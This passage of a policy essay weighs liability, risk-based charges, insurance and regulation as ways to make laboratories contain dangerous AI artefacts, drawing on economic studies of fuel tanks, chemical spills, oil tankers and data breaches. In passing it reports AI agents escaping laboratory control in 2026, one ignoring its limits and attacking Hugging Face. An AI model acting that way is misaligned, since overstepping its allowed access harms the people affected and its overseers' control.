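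The main difficulty is setting the charge. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this kind of work, considered the risk many orders of magnitude lower. Few experiments would go ahead if a regulator based the charge on the first estimate, but the charge would be trivial if it were based on Fouchier's.

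The idea applies best to artefacts that a laboratory stores. A yearly charge on a dangerous dataset or a model deliberately trained to misbehave would give the laboratory a reason to delete it when the study ended, which negligence law barely does. For the dataset with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion leak, the charge would be $20 million a year, or $5 million with the containment measure. A laboratory that kept it for five years would pay five times as much as one that deleted it after a year.

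Charging laboratories for the risk of an accident would work less well for running AI agents than for virology. Virologists have decades of records on laboratory infections, but a test that was safe with one AI model may be dangerous with the next. Collecting the charge through research grants would also miss companies that fund their own work, so a government would need to license or tax them. Even a rough charge could improve decisions about which artefacts to keep, provided nobody treated it as permission to be careless. The laboratory should still owe damages after an accident, perhaps with a credit for the charges it had paid.

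### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. How they apply to containment depends on the accident.

| Consideration | Agent escape with limited damage | Leak or theft that could lead to catastrophe |
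|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The laboratory knows its own tests best, which favours liability | The laboratory knows the model, but a government may know more about foreign spies |
| Ability to pay | Adequate for a large company, doubtful for a contractor | Inadequate for almost everyone, which favours rules |
| Escape from suit | Less likely if the laboratory's logs survive | Likely, because copies are hard to trace and harm may come years later |
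| Cost of the system | Courts act only after harm, but small claims cost too much to bring | Inspecting a few large laboratories is cheap compared with the possible loss |

Liability is a reasonable main instrument for ordinary escapes if victims can recover for the kinds of loss they suffer. For the weights of the most dangerous models, three of the four considerations favour rules. The fourth, the regulator's limited knowledge, is less of an obstacle for storage than for testing, since a regulator can require an isolated server without understanding how the model works. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that using both rules and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. Rules set a minimum that binds even parties who couldn't pay damages or be traced, and liability gives the others a reason to do more where the regulator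 knows too little.

#### Current duties

Several laws now impose such duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, so it may not cover an experimental model that nobody intends to release.

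California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and to give the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but none of the known escapes caused either. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents.

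The American laws mainly cover a few rich companies. They usually exclude small contractors and university groups, even though the threat of damages deters these groups least. A better containment rule would apply the same storage standard to anyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model.

Proposed federal rules have a similar limit. Anthropic's draft bill would cover only companies that have very large models and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of harm on the scale California calls catastrophic, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. A model's escape from its developer's control is one of three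 dangers that would count. No reported incident has come close to causing that much harm.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. It would also place independent evaluators inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which reported both provisions. These evaluators could find weak containment before anyone got hurt. Critics quoted in the same report say the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

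### Should compliance protect a laboratory from suits?

Companies that follow safety rules often want protection from lawsuits in return. Haykel uses the term "carrot" for an arrangement in which a developer accepts outside audits and discloses its practices in exchange for immunity. This could help containment because laboratories would have less reason to avoid investigating their own weaknesses. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would have protected developers that published safety reports from liability for catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

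The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a more careful argument, using a model in which both courts and regulators make mistakes about whether a company should have taken a precaution. A company that fears a mistaken judgment may give up an activity that benefits other people more than itself. Letting regulation replace lawsuits can then be efficient if those benefits exceed the harm from companies that take too few precautions. The argument is strongest for safety research with large public benefits and weaker for commercial development.

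Weil and Arnold reply that a laboratory can already use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Complete immunity for compliance would remove its reason to take any precaution that the rules don't mention. Suppose the rules require a $50 million measure that cuts the yearly chance of the $100 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. A laboratory with $60 billion in assets would buy the $200 million measure to avoid negligence, but with immunity it would buy only the required one, which leaves twice as much risk as the $200 million measure.

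Amodei agrees with Weil and Arnold on this point. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his proposal companies would remain liable in tort even if they complied with the new rules, and that states could adopt stricter ones. A bill has to make this continued liability clear, because judges sometimes read regulation as replacing state tort law. Weil recommends a savings clause, which expressly preserves the right to sue.

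American medical law suggests a way to decide how much protection compliance deserves. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many suits over devices that federal regulators had individually reviewed and approved. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a suit over a drug's warning label although regulators had approved the label. The cases turned on the wording of different statutes, but the thoroughness of the review is a sensible test for AI. A laboratory that has merely published a safety framework has not shown that its containment works. It would have a much better claim to some protection if an independent evaluator had examined and approved its particular test network.

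That protection could be less than full immunity. New Jersey, for example, generally bars punitive damages against the makers of approved drugs but lets patients sue for compensation. A similar rule would protect a well-inspected laboratory from a multibillion-dollar award after a near miss but still make it pay for damage it carelessly caused. The protection should lapse if the laboratory withheld information from the evaluator, since the approval would then be a poor guide to the risk.

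## Evidence that liability changes how hazards are contained

Nobody has measured whether the threat of damages makes AI laboratories more careful, and there are no known damages awards to study. Economists have studied the question for other hazards that can leak, mostly fuel and chemicals. The most detailed study is about petrol stations.

### Leaking fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Steel tanks under petrol stations corrode and leak into groundwater. In 1988 the US government required tank owners to show they could pay to clean up leaks and compensate neighbours. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover these costs. An owner typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new or 30 years old, so the funds gave owners no reason to replace a bad tank. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to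 rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged more to cover riskier tank systems. In 1997 three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new three-tank fibreglass system. For a bare steel system from 1975, two of them quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year, and the third refused to cover it.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.51 leaks per 100 facilities before the change to 2.56 afterwards. Illinois's rate also fell, from 5.23 to 2.82, as new federal standards forced owners everywhere to upgrade or close old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years,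 this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not close a larger share of its stations than Illinois did, but the ones it closed were more prone to leak. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent of closing a leak-prone station would be deleting a dangerous file instead of guarding it better.

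The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Michigan started with more old tanks, so the federal standards may have helped it more. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5, and private insurance would account for about 0.9 fewer leaks per 100 facilities instead of 1.5. But Michigan's rate was consistently above Illinois's through 1995 and below it in most later years, which having more old tanks at the start would not explain by itself. The study also depends on a single change in one state, so something else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed.

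Owners might also have hidden leaks from private insurers to avoid higher premiums, since one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. Inspectors could not detect a leaked dataset in the same way, because it leaves no contaminated soil.

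The study isolates the effect of insurance pricing, not of liability. Michigan's tank owners had to be insured against leaks before and after 1995, but only the private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. The result therefore supports compulsory insurance with prices based on risk, at least where insurers can assess the risk as easily as they can check a tank's age and material.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can produce efficient precautions for fuel tanks even where fines and safety mandates do not. Small firms may ignore the mandates and can escape a fine after a leak by declaring bankruptcy.

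### Strict liability and chemical spills

American states provide a more direct test of liability's effects because they adopted strict liability for cleaning up toxic pollution at different times. Twenty-seven had done so by 1987 and 40 by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used this variation to study injuries from chemical spills in each state between 1987 and 1995.

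The first results were the opposite of what the theory predicts. After adjustment for industry, population and other differences, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states with negligence rules. When the analysis also adjusted for permanent differences between states, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

The likely reason is that spills led states to adopt strict liability, rather than the reverse. States with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. When Alberini and Austin's model accounted for why states adopted strict liability, they found that it made spills less serious. The version of the study they published three years later (Alberini and Austin, 2002) concludes that strict liability reduces both the frequency and severity of releases.

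This evidence for deterrence is fragile because the estimated effect changes sign with the statistical method. The correction predicts which states would adopt strict liability partly from their past spills. Past spills may also predict future spills for reasons unrelated to the law, such as old factories, which would make the correction less reliable. Federal law already imposed strict liability at the worst sites throughout the period, so the study measures only what state law added. The study also mainly concerns cleanup costs, which a state agency can demand without waiting for a victim to sue.

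The same problem would affect any comparison of AI laws. If California adopted strict liability after a series of escapes, a simple comparison might find more escapes in states with strict liability.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

Strict liability may have worked less well on small firms. Alberini and Austin found that smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability, possibly because these firms had specialised in riskier work. In an earlier paper, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, they found that the pattern depended on the chemical. Under strict liability, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate share of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but the liability rule made no apparent difference to the number of halogenated solvent spills.

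A large company can reduce its liability by paying a small one to do dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences released Kepone into the air and the James River, and Kepone dust covered its factory floor. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but Alberini and Austin report that it never paid because by then it was worth $32.

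Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked across the American economy for evidence that companies avoid liability by moving hazardous work to small corporations. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after workers are exposed, which gives a company time to move the work before anyone claims compensation. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

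That effect is surprisingly large, and liability may not have caused all of it. Small companies can enter an industry for many other reasons, including new technology and tax changes. Alberini and Austin found that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow in response to strict liability for pollution. Existing small firms may have taken on riskier work, or large firms may have become safer while small ones did not. Either change would leave small firms with a larger share of the spills.

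This study is unusually relevant to leaked files because they may also cause harm years later. A laboratory could likewise avoid liability by paying a contractor with few assets to store its most dangerous datasets, unless the law also made the laboratory liable for the contractor's failures.

Another solution is to require the small company to carry insurance, as Texas did with oil and gas drillers. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes economist Judson Boomhower's study of how large and small drillers responded to a 2001 law that made them buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms that had better records. A similar rule for AI might lead some contractors to stop testing dangerous models.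 That would be beneficial if laboratories did the work more safely themselves, but harmful if the contractors were independent researchers whose work nobody else would do.

### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let people recover lost profits after a spill and gave tanker owners more reason to prevent one. Congress passed it after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. The Act raised the limits on owners' liability and removed them in cases of gross negligence. It also required spill response plans and, by 2015, double hulls, which can keep the oil in when something pierces the outer hull.

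Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, analysed spills from tankers and barges in American waters from 1976 to 2004. They adjusted for the amount of oil carried, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the share of tankers with double hulls. After the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, there were about 63% fewer spills of over 10,000 gallons than expected from those factors. For spills of more than 1,000 gallons, their estimate implies a fall of about 45%.

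Higher liability took effect at about the same time as better inspections and audits, so the 63% figure reflects their combined effect. It may also include the effect of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, since tanker owners had just seen how a spill could damage an oil company's reputation. Homan and Steiner also estimate that there would have been 26 large spills in 2004 without the Act, instead of the actual five. But they based that projection on only 15 years of data from before the Act, so it is rough at best.

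The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) is more cautious about why spills fell. The drop came between 1990 and 1995, too early for the double-hull rule to have had much effect. Some people in the industry told the council's committee that ships had improved because owners were more aware of their liability. Others mentioned training, or inspections by the companies that hire tankers. The committee could not confirm from its data that the ships had improved.

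Very large spills are so rare that one accident can change the apparent trend. Eighteen spills of more than a million gallons occurred between 1973 and 1990, about one a year, and none occurred in the next five years. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, the chance of five years without such a spill would have been less than 1%. However, spills were already declining in the 1980s, so the risk had probably not stayed the same.

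The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* reported a year after the Act passed that owners around the world were responding by looking for ways to shield themselves from unlimited liability, and that industry officials thought some of these could increase the chance of a spill. The officials had an interest in saying so, and the next few years did not bear out their warning. The tanker record suggests that higher liability combined with inspection can accompany a large improvement, though nobody can say how much each contributed.

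### Data breaches and biological laboratories

The theft of personal data is more like the theft of model weights than an oil spill is. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that state laws requiring companies to tell people when their data may have been stolen reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The estimate is based on reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009.

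This modest effect comes from a duty to disclose, not a duty to pay damages. Companies may have improved their security to avoid an embarrassing announcement, but some of the benefit could have come from customers who changed their passwords or watched their bank accounts after being warned. People harmed by a leaked exploit often cannot protect themselves as easily.

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined more than 230 federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered them free credit monitoring. The study does not measure whether lawsuits improved security. If the offers themselves discouraged lawsuits, a company could cheaply reduce its legal risk after a breach without making the next one less likely.

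*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used encryption, and losses through insiders and missing equipment increased. Encryption does little against someone who already has access, so a court or insurer that rewarded such a visible measure without looking at staff access could encourage the wrong precaution. AI laboratories have the same weakness if many employees can copy their models.

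There is no well-known statistical study of whether liability makes biological laboratories safer. Such a study would be difficult because serious escapes are rare and many laboratories belong to governments, which are often hard to sue. The neglected drains at Pirbright fit the theory that weak liability leads to weak containment, but a single site without a comparison cannot show that stronger liability would have led to their repair.

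### How similar are these hazards to AI artefacts?

Escaped agents are reasonably similar to the hazards in these studies because they have already caused several accidents, most of the known losses are small, and investigators can identify the source from a laboratory's logs. Leaked files are much less similar to those hazards.

| Hazard | What the evidence mainly tests | How often it happens | Can others trace it? | Typical loss |
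|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-tank leak | Insurance pricing | About 6,300 a year in the US | Yes, by testing the soil | About $125,000 to clean up |
| Chemical spill | Strict liability | Often; about 13 injuries per state a year | Usually | Varies widely |
| Tanker spill | Liability and regulation together | A few large spills a year by 2004 | Usually | Occasionally enormous |
| Data breach | Duty to disclose | Very often | Often only if the company reports it | Small for most people |
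| Escaped AI agent | No study yet | Several known in 2026 | Yes, if the laboratory keeps logs | Mostly staff time so far |
| Leaked AI weights or dataset | No study yet | Unknown | Seldom | Possibly enormous |

Evidence from frequent accidents may overstate the effect of liability on rare ones. A company that owns 100 petrol stations can expect several leaks a year, so its managers soon see the cost of bad tanks. The manager of an AI laboratory may never see a serious leak.

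Researchers would learn more about how liability affects AI containment by measuring precautions than by counting accidents, which will take too long to give an answer. If six laboratories each have a 2% yearly chance of a serious leak, there will be about one leak every eight years. If liability halved the risk, there would be one about every 17 years, and it could take many decades to tell that difference from luck. Researchers could instead record how many copies of a dangerous model each laboratory keeps, how many people can access them, and how many agent tests run on isolated machines. Laboratories would need to share this information, preferably before a new liability law took effect.

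### What the AI laboratories changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training or testing in 2026 and moved staff to security before any court had awarded damages. OpenAI says it also slowed its development and held back a model, and Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations.

These measures were probably expensive. Pausing work on a leading model delays a product that may earn billions of dollars, while most of the known harm from the escapes consists of investigation and repair. Hugging Face said within weeks that it would not sue, and the non-profit that sued OpenAI asked for no damages. If liability was the main reason for the pauses, the companies must have been thinking about a much larger future accident rather than the claims they already faced.

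A laboratory also has reasons other than liability to stop an agent that ignores its limits, since the agent could damage the laboratory's systems or steal its secrets. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation for OpenAI, which restarted its tests quickly in July. Publicity may also have played a part, because OpenAI made broader changes after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. But by then OpenAI also knew more about how dangerous the agents were, so the timing does not prove that publicity caused the changes.

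Pressure from customers is another plausible reason for companies to contain hazards. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts needs to trust the agent to stay within its instructions. If the business loses that trust, it can leave immediately, whereas a court case may take years. This pressure is strongest for agents that a company sells, and weak for a research dataset that customers have never heard of.

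The companies also faced a real prospect of regulation, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Florida were already pursuing OpenAI. Voluntary pauses could help a company persuade politicians that stricter rules were unnecessary, or that it should help write them. A company that expected to lose control of its development would have a strong reason to slow down even if it expected to pay no damages.

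Anthropic's share offering created a further incentive to prevent escapes, because a serious one could delay the sale or lower the price. This incentive comes partly from liability, since investors pay less for a company that may owe large damages. Concern about reputation also overlaps with concern about lawsuits, because lawsuits and bad publicity lead to each other. Even an honest manager might not be able to say which concern mattered most.

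#### What company filings reveal

Anthropic's filing is evidence that the company expects liability, but weaker evidence that liability has changed its conduct. In the filing, the company warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which implies that it considers very large claims possible. This warning is more specific than the usual statement that a company may face lawsuits.

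But companies have a legal reason to list such risks even if they leave their test networks unchanged. Under American securities law, investors can sue if a company selling shares leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers tend to include anything that might matter. A warning is easy to add and protects the company if the accident it describes happens.

Anthropic's disclosed promises of unlimited reimbursement are weak evidence about liability to strangers, because a company makes such promises to its business partners. Its copyright settlement shows that AI companies can face very large bills, but that dispute was about how Anthropic obtained books, not about containment.

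Money set aside for claims would be stronger evidence. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the amount can reasonably be estimated, so a laboratory that recorded such a loss for an escape would be acknowledging that it expected to pay. A rise in containment spending after a court widened liability would be stronger still, especially if laboratories outside that court's jurisdiction did not increase theirs.

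Changes in how laboratories handle less visible artefacts would also help to distinguish the effect of liability from that of publicity. Publicity gives a laboratory a reason to improve its agent tests, which are under public scrutiny, but much less reason to lock up an old file about pathogens or delete a model that researchers trained to misbehave. If laboratories begin to take those precautions after a credible threat of damages, without a scandal, liability will be a more convincing explanation than it is for the pauses of 2026.
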